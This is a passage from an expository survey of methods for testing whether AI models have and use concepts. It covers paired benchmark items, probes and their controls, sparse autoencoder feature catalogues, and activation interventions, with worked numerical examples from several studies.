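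The paper's results with different prompts also count against the rule. Across the whole benchmark, a short description of the relevant concept raised accuracy by over 6%, more than any other prompt, including one that named the concept without describing it. Li, Gao and colleagues suggest that the description cued "latent knowledge" that the models already had but couldn't easily reach. If so, at least some of the failures were not due to missing knowledge.

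The description could also have taught the models something or given away an answer. The benchmark briefly defines object permanence as the idea that objects "do not cease to exist when they are no longer perceived", which comes close to answering a question about a hidden ball. Reversed pairs could help separate these explanations. A description that only pushes a model towards one answer should make it do worse on the changed version, while one that helps it use a concept it already has should improve its answers on both. The reported gain was for the full benchmark, so it doesn't show whether the models improved on both versions.

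On the pairs, most models did better than chance on both versions but worse than people. Some large models, including GPT-4o, did well on the standard versions and worse than chance on the changed ones. These models date from 2025 or earlier. The 45 pairs cover 12 abilities, an average of fewer than four pairs per ability, which is too few to diagnose one concept in one model.

### Defining a concept without being able to use it

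Another kind of paired test asks a model to define a concept and then to use it. In an example from *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked whether the words rhymed, it correctly answered that they didn't.

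Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. A few well-chosen questions can rule all of these out. They call such a set of questions a *keystone*. More formally, let f(x) be a learner's judgement of whether x is a correct use of the concept, and f*(x) the correct judgement. A set of questions S is a keystone if, for any person:

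f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S implies f = f*

A model has "potemkin understanding" of a concept if it correctly answers every question in a set S but gets other questions about the concept wrong. The name comes from Potemkin villages, fake settlements built to impress visitors.

The study used definitions as keystones. Seven models from 2024 and early 2025 defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. After defining a concept correctly, the models failed 40% of the time when producing an example, 40% when editing one, and about 28% when judging whether something was an example. Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the last rate so that guessing would score 1, and the resulting figure of 0.55 makes the task with the fewest mistakes look like the one with the most.

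The comparison with people is also weaker than it seems, because no human group did the tasks. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that they think nobody who understood the concept would make. But students can memorise a definition without being able to apply it, much as two-year-olds can recite number words without knowing what most of them mean.

When a model defines a concept correctly but then misuses it, the model may lack the concept and have learned only the words. It may also have the concept but struggle with the task, since a poem needs words that both make sense and rhyme. GPT-4o correctly judged that its own rhyme had failed, which supports the second explanation in that case.

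Mancoridis and colleagues tested this more widely by prompting models to write an example or a non-example of a concept, then asking them in a separate conversation which it was. The paper's scores double the rate of disagreement. Without the doubling, the label disagreed with the original request 32% of the time for GPT-4o and less than 2% of the time for o3-mini. A model with a consistent but mistaken concept should give matching answers, so frequent disagreement suggests another problem, which might be a conflict between different versions of the concept or a failure to write what was requested.

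The opposite pattern also occurs. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) found that models could recognise when someone had used a technical term in the wrong context, but were unreliable at judging definitions and sometimes rejected correct ones. Neither defining a concept nor recognising its misuse is enough to show that a model understands it.

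### Doing part of the task for the model

A model has to complete several steps to answer a question, and a wrong answer doesn't show which one failed. If a researcher completes one step for the model and the answers improve, that step was probably part of the problem. Chen and Klahr's lesson on fair experiments similarly supplied a principle that children hadn't worked out from questions alone.

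*What Makes a Gavagai?* (Ogata, Nishimura and Nakashima, November 2026) used this method to test how models learn new visual concepts. The title comes from a problem Quine posed. If someone says "gavagai" when a rabbit appears, the word might refer to the rabbit, a part of it or something else in the scene.

In the main test, a model is shown one example of an unnamed concept and up to five images that are not examples. It then decides whether a new image fits the concept. The images show animals with unusual combinations of shape, texture and pattern, such as a horse with sheep's wool and tiger stripes. If that horse is the example and a dog with the same wool and stripes is not an example, the concept must depend on shape. If the dog is replaced with a scaly horse that has the same stripes, the concept must depend on texture. The example and the new images stay the same, but the right answers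 change, so a model that always goes by shape will fail.

Ogata and colleagues report *balanced accuracy*, the average of a model's accuracy on images that fit the concept and its accuracy on images that don't. A model that guesses or always gives the same answer scores about 0.5. With minimal instructions, GPT-6.1 Terra scored 0.714 and Gemini 4 Argon scored 0.748. When the prompt explained that the concept depended on exactly one of shape, texture and pattern, the scores rose to 0.886 and 0.904. This could mean the models were able to find the concept all along but didn't know which properties to consider.

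The longer prompt also removed an ambiguity. Without it, the examples didn't settle whether the concept was "horse" or "woolly horse", so even a model that reasoned well could get the answer wrong. Ogata and colleagues tested the two parts of the hint separately on six openly available models. For Gemma 4 31B, naming the three properties raised the score from 0.631 to 0.656, while explaining only that a single property mattered lowered it to 0.593. In that model, the benefit came from being told which properties to consider. They didn't test the two parts separately on GPT-6.1 Terra or Gemini 4 Argon.

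They then tested 16 openly available models with different parts of the task already done. In one version, a model received text descriptions based on its own earlier readings of the images. In another, it received correct descriptions. In the easiest version, it also received the rule and only had to apply it. The table gives balanced accuracy for the largest model in each of three families.

| Model | Images | Its own descriptions | Correct descriptions | Correct descriptions and the rule |
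|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.659 | 0.714 | 0.777 | 1.000 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.671 | 0.719 | 0.849 | 1.000 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 0.617 | 0.681 | 0.959 | 1.000 |

The three models had similar scores with images, but for different reasons. InternVL gained 0.278 when correct descriptions replaced its own and only 0.041 more from being given the rule, so its main problem was misreading the images. Qwen gained only 0.063 from correct descriptions but 0.223 from being given the rule, so it mostly had trouble working out what the examples had in common. Nearly all the smaller models could also apply a rule once they had it.

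These differences can hide a model's trouble reading images, because a model that can't work out the rule will gain little from correct descriptions. Ogata and colleagues therefore also tried the reverse, keeping each model's own descriptions and using a computer program to work out the rule. For 13 of the 16 models, both methods identified the same main problem. Gemma 4 31B was an exception. It scored 0.793 when the program worked out the rule and 0.849 with correct descriptions, so misreading the images mattered at least as much as reasoning errors.

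Replacing images with text also changes the task. Gemma 4 12B scored 0.610 with images but 0.553 with correct descriptions, although the descriptions should have made the task easier. And each model described the images in response to a separate prompt, so its descriptions may not match the information it uses when it classifies an image directly.

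## Reading concepts from a network's activations

Under the working definition, having a concept requires an internal state that tracks the property. A child's answers, or a model's answers in a paired test, are only indirect evidence of that state. In a neural network, researchers can look for the state itself because they can record every activation. They usually train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts a property of the input from the activations alone. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about the property, but researchers need an intervention to find out whether the network uses that information.

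### How a probe works

Suppose a network takes in pictures of two rows of counters, and we want to know whether any of its layers tracks which row has more. The procedure is as follows:

1. Run the network on many pictures and record the activations of one layer for each picture. This gives a list of numbers, h, which is often several thousand numbers long.
2. Label each picture 1 if the top row has more counters and 0 if the bottom row does.
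3. Train a classifier to predict the labels from the activations, without changing the network itself.
4. Test the classifier on new pictures. If the two labels are equally common, guessing gives 50%.

The simplest classifier is a *linear probe*:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Like a unit in the network, the probe computes a weighted sum of its inputs, w·h, and adds an adjustable number, b. The function sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) then turns the total into a probability, p, between 0 and 1. If p is above 0.5, the probe classifies the top row as having more.

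The last layer of an image classifier works much like a probe. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained only that layer of the bird classifier, they in effect trained a probe for birds.

### How a probe can learn the proxy

Suppose the layer has just two activations. The first tracks number and is 1 when the top row has more counters and −1 when the bottom row does. The second tracks length and is 3 when the top row is longer and −3 when the bottom row is. In all the training pictures, the longer row also has more counters.

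Number and length predict the labels equally well in these pictures, but the length activation is three times as large. Each training step changes a weight in proportion to the activation it multiplies, so if both weights start at zero, the weight on length grows three times as fast. The probe might learn a weight of 0.5 on number and 1.5 on length, with b = 0. The table shows its answers.

| Picture | Number activation | Length activation | w·h + b | p | Probe's answer |
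|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row has more and is longer | 1 | 3 | 5 | 0.99 | Top (right) |
| Bottom row has more and is longer | −1 | −3 | −5 | 0.01 | Bottom (right) |
| Top row has more but is shorter | 1 | −3 | −4 | 0.02 | Bottom (wrong) |
| Bottom row has more but is shorter | −1 | 3 | 4 | 0.98 | Top (wrong) |

The conflict items in the last two rows show that the probe mostly tracks length. A researcher who tested it only on new pictures of the first two kinds would find it always right, and might conclude that it had detected the network's concept of number.

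The first activation gives the right answer every time, so the conflict items also don't show that the network lacks a way to track number. To detect that activation, the researcher has to train a new probe on an equal mix of ordinary and conflict items. Length no longer predicts the label in that mix, so the new probe relies on the number activation and gets every picture right. In a network without that activation, the new probe would do no better than guessing.

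### Checks on what a probe has learned

A probe can also succeed by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied this problem in ELMo, an early language model. They trained probes to predict from ELMo's activations whether each word in a sentence was a noun, a verb or one of 43 other types. They then made a *control task* by giving every word in the vocabulary a random type, which it kept wherever it appeared. Grammar is no help with these labels, so a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its label. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

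selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

This selectivity differs from the one Li, Zhang and colleagues measured with the car-wash questions, but both subtract the score a learner could get without the concept.

A linear probe got 97.2% of the real labels and 71.2% of the random ones right, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0. A probe with an extra layer of 1,000 units got 97.3% and 92.8% right, so its selectivity was only 4.5. The larger probe could memorise labels so well that its accuracy on the real ones was weak evidence about ELMo. When Hewitt and Liang cut the extra layer to 10 units, selectivity rose to 16.6 and accuracy on the real labels hardly changed.

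*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of AI models, still presents control tasks as a baseline for probes, but they have flaws. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb but always has the same label in the control task. The random labels are therefore unlike natural language, and pure memorisation is the best way to learn them. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that got 74% of the random labels right, only 20 points below its score on the real ones. Judged by that gap, it was the least selective probe in the comparison, but another test in the same study indicated the opposite. Using the gap to judge a probe relies on the assumption that success with random labels is due entirely to the probe, although activations that clearly identify each word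 would also make the labels easier to memorise.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort it takes to learn the labels. Imagine that Alice has the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. She sends a small first batch in full. Both of them then train the same probe on that batch and use its predictions to shorten the next one, and so on. If the probe gives the correct label a probability of p, sending that label costs:

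−log₂(p) bits

A label takes one bit to encode if the probe gives it a probability of 0.5, and about 0.01 bits if the probe gives it 0.99. The total for all the labels is the *description length*. It is shorter when the probe can learn the pattern from a few examples than when it has to memorise the labels one by one.

For ELMo's first layer, a large probe correctly predicted 97.5% of the real labels and 91.9% of the random ones. The description lengths differed much more, at 96 kilobits for the real labels and 515 for the random ones, compared with about 5,100 for sending the labels without a probe. In the layer below, which represents each word without its context, the probe did better on the random labels (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), so its selectivity was negative. But the real labels had the shorter description, at 173 kilobits against 302.

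Neither check would catch the flawed probe for number. It would fail to learn random labels, and it would learn the real ones from a handful of pictures, because length is an easy pattern to pick up. Researchers who suspect a particular proxy can design a control for it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will lead to a correct answer when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position, which left position as the only useful clue. All 50 of the real probes in the main results beat these controls.

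When nobody knows what the proxy might be, the best check is to try the probe in new contexts. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained probes to predict whether a language model's answer was correct. They used four models with 7 or 8 billion weights and ten sets of questions, including trivia, arithmetic and film reviews. They measured each probe by its *AUC*, the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

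For one model, Mistral-7b-instruct, the best probe for trivia had an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.75 for the best method that used only the probabilities of the words in the answer. When Orgad and colleagues tested probes on question sets not used to train them, most still did better than guessing, but they rarely beat the method based on word probabilities. Probes transferred better between tasks that needed similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. They apparently relied on several signs of a correct answer, each useful for certain tasks, rather than on a general sign of truth.

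### Answers that models can rank but don't give

Orgad and colleagues also had the models answer each question 30 times and used the probe to pick one answer. This raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points in some groups of questions where a model was usually wrong, or gave a right and a wrong answer about equally often. The activations evidently contained information about correctness that the models' usual answers didn't reflect.

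Some of that information may concern only how uncertain the model is, and a model can be unsure of a wrong answer without having the right one. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, therefore measured whether a model can rank the possible answers to a single question. They define its knowledge of a fact as:

K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs of a right and a wrong answer)

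The score can come from the model's output, such as the probability of producing the answer or of replying "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. It can also come from a linear probe on the activations. Gekhman and colleagues say the model has *hidden knowledge* if the probe gives a higher K than every score based on the output.

Gemma 2 9B was asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and the model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76, "Volvo" 0.01 and "Volvo Buses" almost zero. Each of the two right answers was paired with each of the four wrong ones, making eight pairs. Ranking the answers by probability put three pairs in the right order, so K was 3/8. Asking the model whether each answer was true gave 5/8, and the probe put all eight pairs in the right order. But the probe gave even "Volvo Buses" a score of only 0.465, so the activations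 favored the right answers over the wrong ones without strongly marking them as correct.

The full test had about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each question from each of three models with 7 to 9 billion weights, and added the right answer if it hadn't come up. For every model and every kind of question, the probe gave a higher K than any score based on the model's output. The relative gap averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For about 7% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model hadn't produced a correct answer in 1,000 attempts.

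The probe could have learned to favour likely answers instead of correct ones, because the researchers trained it on the right answers the model was most likely to give and on wrong answers from random sampling. But favouring likely answers would have counted against those that never came up in 1,000 attempts, so it can't explain the most extreme cases. A better alternative explanation is that the model had partial knowledge. For example, if the activations reflect that an author is French, that may be enough to rank a French name above the others, even if they don't record who wrote the book.

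*Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (He, Nie and colleagues, 2024) reports an even larger gap for grammar. Like Hu and Frank, the researchers compared asking a model which of two sentences is better with checking which one it assigns a higher probability. They added a third test, a probe that classifies each sentence from the model's activations. Some pairs tested form, such as "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim", and others tested meaning, such as "A whisk adds air to a mixture" and "A cup adds air to a mixture".

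On syntax, the probes scored 97% on average, while the models' answers to direct questions scored 56.1%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. All the methods gave lower scores for meaning than for form. The models had 7 to 8 billion weights, and He and colleagues tested each one before and after the training that turns it into a chatbot. That training made the models better at answering questions about form but hardly changed the probes' scores, which suggests it mainly helped the models express what they had already learned.

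The gap between 97% and 56.1% probably overstates how much information the models had but didn't use in their answers, because the probes trained on many labelled pairs, whereas the models got only a question. He and colleagues also trained probes on a fixed random vector for each sentence, and lowered the main score if these probes did better than chance. This check tests whether a probe can succeed by recognising individual sentences, but it doesn't rule out a probe relying on a proxy encoded in the activations, such as a word that appears more often in the ungrammatical sentences.

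### Failing to see and failing to know

A wrong answer about a picture can also come from failing to recognise what is in it. *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?* found that vision-language models recalled about half as many facts about something when they had to identify it from an image. Probes flagged unreliable answers with over 92% accuracy. Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLMs Need Words*, found that these models often fail to distinguish fine visual details even when their activations contain the necessary information. The researchers attribute this to training that concentrates on turning images into words.

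A warning that an answer is unreliable doesn't say what went wrong. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, tried to predict the cause from the activations before the model had answered. They used four openly available models and almost 7,000 questions about celebrities, landmarks, logos, paintings, plants and animals. First they sorted each model's errors by their cause, using a series of tests:

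1. They asked whether the picture showed the correct person or thing, and then asked about three wrong names. If the model didn't say yes to the first and no to the other three, they recorded an *unknown entity*.
2. If the model passed, they asked the factual question, such as "What year was this actor born?"
3. If the answer was wrong, they asked again with the name included: "What year was Tom Cruise born?" If the model now got it right, they recorded an *unrecallable fact*. If it was still wrong, they recorded an *unknown fact*.

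An unknown fact is like a missing concept, and an unrecallable fact is like a concept that the model has but doesn't apply. On the questions about celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings, about 37% of all cases were unknown facts and between 14% and 21% were unrecallable facts.

Vo and colleagues then trained a probe for each step. They scored each probe from 0 to 100 on how many of the relevant cases it found and how many of its detections were correct. The score from guessing depends on how common the cases are.

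| What the probe had to predict | Best probe | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model recognises what is in the picture | 86.7 | 74.5 |
| Whether a damaged image caused the failure to recognise it | 97.0 | 31.4 |
| Whether the model will answer correctly after recognising it | 62.7 | 29.6 |
| Whether an error is an unknown or an unrecallable fact | 53.5 | 49.8 |

The 97.0 is less impressive than it looks because Vo and colleagues made the damaged images themselves by adding blur, noise and other flaws to clear pictures, so the probe only had to detect those flaws. The probes did worst at telling an unknown fact from one that couldn't be recalled, the distinction that matters most for choosing a remedy.

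Errors in the labels for that last step may partly explain this result, because a model can guess a birth year correctly on the second attempt, or know a fact and still miss it when given the name. The probes also read activations from the original question, before the model was given the name. If the model hadn't yet connected the face with its stored facts about the actor, those activations might not contain any sign of what it would recall later.

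Vo and colleagues also used the probes to choose a remedy for each question, which GPT-5 then carried out by repairing the image, identifying what was in it, rewriting the question or supplying facts. Accuracy rose by 31 to 39 percentage points. In most cases, supplying facts produced the largest part of the gain. Supplying a fact can help a model whether it lacked the fact or only failed to recall it, so the improvement is weak evidence that the probes had found the right cause.

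### Why a failed probe doesn't prove absence

Gekhman and colleagues point out that one successful probe is enough to show that hidden knowledge exists, and that they didn't search for the best one. To show that a network has no state tracking a concept, researchers would have to show that every probe they could have used would fail. A probe can fail for at least three reasons even when the information is there.

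The information may be in a form that a linear probe can't use. Suppose one activation is 1 if the top row has six counters and −1 if it has five, and another does the same for the bottom row. The rows have the same number when the two activations are equal. No linear probe can get all four combinations right, because no weighted sum of the activations separates the two equal combinations from the two unequal ones.

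A probe with an extra layer can solve this problem, but the probe may then be doing the comparison itself. Although the network has recorded the number in each row, its activations don't show that it compares them. Hewitt and Liang note that if the activations preserve all the information in the input, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. Such a probe could also find the number of objects in a digital photograph. A strong probe can therefore supply a concept that the network lacks, while a weak one can miss a concept that it has.

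Much research on networks' internals assumes that concepts are represented linearly, meaning that each corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. Researchers writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series about how neural networks work internally, think that most methods could adapt if some concepts took up several dimensions. They say it would be "back to the drawing board" if the representations weren't linear at all.

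Researchers may also miss a concept by looking at the wrong layer or the wrong position in the text. In Llama 2, He and colleagues found that the activations for different kinds of grammatical error formed clear clusters from the middle layers onwards, but the clusters disappeared in the last layer. When Mistral-7b-instruct writes "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the word "Hartford" is the best place to look for signs that the answer is correct. On trivia, Orgad and colleagues got an AUC of 0.85 at the answer itself but only 0.71 at the end of the response. Vo and colleagues' probe for damaged images scored 97.0 at the end of the image and 61.6 at the end of the prompt, while the probe for correct answers did much better near the end of the prompt.

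A third possibility is that there are too few labelled examples. If a layer has 4,000 activations and the researcher has 200 labelled pictures, a linear probe can almost always fit the training labels perfectly, even if they are random. Many of the weights that fit will fail on new pictures, although better weights exist. Hewitt and Liang found that using less training data made probes for parts of speech more selective. But when the task was to predict which word each word depends on grammatically, less data made the probes considerably less accurate.

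Small test sets also make a probe's accuracy hard to interpret. On 40 test items with two equally likely answers, guessing will usually score between 35% and 65%, so a probe that is right 60% of the time often can't be distinguished from guessing. With 1,000 items, the range for guessing shrinks to about 47% to 53%.

Failure to find a concept in a network is stronger evidence that the concept is absent if the same procedure has found it in networks known to have it. Suppose the procedure finds the concept in 90% of networks that have it and wrongly reports it in 5% of networks that lack it. A failure is then 9.5 times as likely if the concept is absent (95%) as if it is present (10%). If the procedure finds the concept in only half of the networks that have it, and the rate of wrong reports stays the same, a failure is just 1.9 times as likely if the concept is absent. Researchers can estimate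 these rates by training some networks with the concept and others without it, although a concept taught deliberately may be easier to find than one learned from ordinary data.

### Catalogues of learned features

A probe tests for one concept chosen in advance. Researchers can instead try to list everything a network has learned and see whether the concept is on the list. The network's individual units, or neurons, are the obvious place to start, though they can be hard to interpret. For example, one neuron in an image-recognition network responds both to the faces of cats and to the fronts of cars (Anthropic, 2023).

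A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, smaller network that researchers train to break activations down into simpler parts. It first turns the activations h into a much longer list of numbers, f, and then tries to reconstruct h from that list:

f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂f + b₂

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Training adjusts the W's and b's to reduce the reconstruction error, the difference between h and ĥ. It also penalises large totals in f, so that only a few of the numbers in f are above zero for any given input. If this works, one number might be active only for cat faces and another only for cars. Researchers or a language model then look at the inputs that activate each number and give it a label such as "cat faces". This produces a catalogue of learned features, often with tens of thousands of entries.

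Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, use these catalogues to find out which concepts a model handles badly. For each feature, they calculate the model's average score on a benchmark, giving more weight to questions on which the feature is more active:

feature score = Σ(model's score × feature's activation) / Σ(feature's activation)

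If a feature has an activation of 0.6 on a question the model got right and 0.2 on one it got wrong, its score is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. For Llama 3.1 8B on ten benchmarks, the lowest-scoring features included some for palindromes, periods of time and politely rejecting requests. Bohacek and colleagues point out that a low score can also mean that the feature tends to be active on hard questions.

This method can't find a missing concept. The autoencoder learns its features from the model's activations, so a concept that leaves no trace in them has no feature that could score low. A low-scoring feature more likely indicates a concept that the model has in a partial or flawed form, or has but can't apply.

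The labels also need checking. One feature in Llama 3.1 8B was labelled as being about adjusting image contrast, although the model takes in only text. The feature was active on file information, editing scripts and tutorials about images. It might track photo-editing vocabulary without anything we would call a concept of contrast.

A concept's absence from the catalogue isn't good evidence that the model lacks it either. The autoencoder may have split the concept among several features, merged it with another one or lost it in the reconstruction error. Bohacek and colleagues compared the catalogues for two models and found similar themes, divided into features differently. Llama had a feature for explaining how long things take, but the closest match in Gemma's smaller catalogue was a broader feature for dates and sequences of numbers. Someone who searched Gemma's catalogue for "duration"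 might wrongly conclude that the model had no such concept.

More recent work has returned to individual neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that researchers can describe a language model's computations using neurons from one main part of the model, and that they need no more neurons than autoencoder features to do so. This makes a complete inventory more plausible, because the neurons are a fixed set that researchers can count, and using them directly avoids the autoencoder's reconstruction error.

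An inventory of neurons can still miss a concept, because a concept can depend on a combination of neurons, none of which tracks it alone, just as no single activation in the example with five or six counters shows whether the rows match. Researchers also have to infer what each neuron responds to from the inputs they try. If none of those inputs separates number from length, they could label a neuron that tracks number as "length".

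## Changing activations to test whether a concept is used

A probe can find information in a network's activations that the network doesn't use to produce its answers. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, found an example in BERT, an early language model that predicts words from their context. A linear probe on BERT's last layer detected with 85% accuracy whether a word began a phrase. When the researchers removed this information from the activations, BERT predicted words as well as before.

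To remove a property, they trained a probe to detect it and deleted the directions the probe used. They repeated this with new probes on what was left until no probe could do better than always giving the most common label. For comparison, they deleted the same number of random directions. BERT's input in this test included the word it had to predict, so it got 94% right before anything was deleted.

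| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Words right after removal | Words right after random deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Part of speech, broad | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Part of speech, detailed | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Grammatical role | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

BERT apparently uses parts of speech, because removing them did far more harm than random deletions. The evidence for grammatical role is weaker, because removing it took out 738 of the layer's 768 directions, and deleting that many at random was almost as harmful. The phrase result applies only to the last layer, and BERT may use phrase boundaries only in earlier ones.

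### Removing, adding and swapping

An *intervention* changes some activations partway through a network and lets the remaining layers compute an answer from the altered values. Suppose a layer has two activations, and researchers have found one direction that tracks which row has more counters and another that tracks which row is longer:

number direction = (0.6, 0.8)

length direction = (0.8, −0.6)

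Both are *unit* directions, meaning the squares of their entries add up to 1. The value along a direction w is the weighted sum w·h, as in a linear probe, where h is the activations. For one picture, h = (1, −2). The number value is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × (−2) = −1, so the bottom row has more counters. The length value is 0.8 × 1 + (−0.6) × (−2) = 2, so the top row is longer. The picture is a conflict item because the longer row has fewer counters.

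*Removing* a direction sets its value to zero:

h' = h − (w·h)w

Removing length gives (1, −2) − 2 × (0.8, −0.6) = (−0.6, −0.8). The number value is still −1.

*Adding* to a direction raises or lowers its value by an amount α that the researcher chooses:

h' = h + αw

*Swapping* replaces the value with the one from another input, whose activations are s:

h' = h + (w·s − w·h)w

If s = (−1, 2), its number value is 1. Swapping this value into the first picture gives (1, −2) + (1 − (−1)) × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.2, −0.4). The number value is now 1 and the length value is still 2. If number controls the answer, the answer should change from "bottom" to "top". If length controls it, the network should answer "top" before and after the swap.

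Now suppose a network adds the two values and answers "top" when the total is positive. The table compares it with a network that tracks only length. The right answer is "bottom".

| Intervention | Network tracks number and length | Network tracks only length |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 + 2 = 1, "top" (wrong) | 2, "top" (wrong) |
| Remove length | −1, "bottom" (right) | 0, no preference |
| Triple the number value | −3 + 2 = −1, "bottom" (right) | 2, "top" (wrong) |
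| Reverse length | −1 − 2 = −3, "bottom" (right) | −2, "bottom" (right) |

If suppressing the proxy makes the model answer many conflict items correctly, the target concept was available. If strengthening the target has the same effect, the target was present but too weak to outweigh the proxy. If neither helps, the result is inconclusive, because the concept may be missing or the researchers may have changed the wrong direction or layer.

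The last row of the table shows how suppression can mislead. If researchers suppress the proxy so strongly that they reverse it, even a network with no representation of number gets every conflict item right, because there are only two answers and the reversed proxy favors the correct one. Strengthening can mislead too if it adds a fixed amount in the direction of "bottom", because this lets the researcher choose the answer. Tripling the number value avoids this problem because it keeps whatever the network had computed about the rows.

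### Why a model calls 9.11 larger than 9.8

In 2024 Transluce, a research lab, studied a language model that called 9.11 larger than 9.8. The model's answers improved when the researchers suppressed neurons tied to dates and Bible verses. The date 9/11 comes after 9/8, and Bible verse 9:11 comes after 9:8, so the model may have used the order of dates or verses to compare the numbers.

The improvement suggests that the model could compare decimals but that these associations interfered. Asking about 9.11 and 9.25, where the later date is also the larger number, would help check this. With the neurons suppressed, a model that can compare decimals should still answer correctly, while one that has only been pushed away from later dates should start getting it wrong.

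*Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (Sandoval, 2025) found that whether Llama 3.1 8B made the same mistake depended on the format of the prompt. The model was wrong every time when the question followed "Q:" and the answer followed "A:", but right every time when the question was simply followed by "Answer:". In the simpler format, it also correctly chose 7.9 over 7.85 when 7.9 came second, so it wasn't just choosing the first number.

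Sandoval then copied activations from the simple format into the failing one. Copying a whole layer produced nonsense such as "://://php", but copying only layer 10's attention output produced the right answer. Copying in the other direction made the simple format fail.

This is good evidence that something in that layer affects the answer, but almost all of it comes from one pair of numbers. Sandoval ran each format 1,000 times, but the model was set to always choose the most probable next word, so the repetition adds little. Only two of the five pairs produced the mistake in the failing format, and copying the activations fixed one of those two. The copied activations also came from a correct run on the same question, so they may have carried over the answer instead of restoring the model's ability to compare. Copying activations from a run on 7.85 and 7.9, where the second number is larger,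 would help distinguish these explanations. If the model still chose 9.8, the first number in its own question, the copied activations probably didn't just carry over "choose the second".

### A familiar name as a proxy for knowing the answer

Both studies of 9.11 used models from 2024 or earlier, and so did the best-known intervention on invented answers. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. When they asked it for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous one that he hadn't written, but when they asked about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, it replied that it couldn't name one with confidence.

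Lindsey and colleagues broke the model's activations down into features, traced how the features influenced each other, and tested the result by changing features in the original model. One group of features, labelled "can't answer", was active by default whenever a user asked a question. Features for familiar names and known answers suppressed that group. For example, the model could say that Michael Jordan played basketball, but declined to say which sport the unknown Michael Batkin played. When they strengthened the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin, the model named sports apparently at random, including chess.

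Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active on the question about Karpathy. Strongly suppressing them made the model decline to answer. It seems that the familiar name had served as a proxy for knowing the answer, and that the model could decline once the proxy was gone.

It is less clear that the model could tell which of Karpathy's papers it knew. Suppressing the same features in the question about Jordan sometimes made it respond with words such as "Hypothetical", although it knew the answer, so suppressing them may make the model more hesitant in general. Lindsey and colleagues also had to make changes much larger than the features' normal activations, and activating the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make the model decline to answer the question about Jordan. They think they found only part of the mechanism.

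Their swap of Texas for California gives clearer evidence that the model uses a concept. The model completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". When the researchers suppressed its Texas features and activated the California features they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". We would expect this answer if the model had looked up the capital of whichever state its activations represented, whereas a push away from "Austin" could have produced any other word.

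*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a more precise swap and applies related methods to newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each word in the vocabulary, the researchers estimate a direction by averaging, over 1,000 prompts, how changes to an activation affect the chance that the model will produce that word, now or later. They can then read an activation's values along two words' directions and swap them, leaving the part perpendicular to both directions unchanged.

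In the same work, the researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. The model then behaved better even when it wasn't interrupted. Removing concepts such as "honest" and "integrity" from its activations largely reversed the improvement, which suggests that the model was using those concepts and hadn't just learned to recite them.

### Letter counts and sign errors

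Recent studies of simple mistakes show how much a diagnosis depends on which interventions researchers try. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, asked language models with 2 to 9 billion weights how many times a letter appears in a word. The correct answer was always one, two or three. Most models scored close to the 33% expected from guessing, and some nearly always answered "1". But probes could read the count from the activations at the end of the word with over 80% accuracy, even when the model's answer was wrong.

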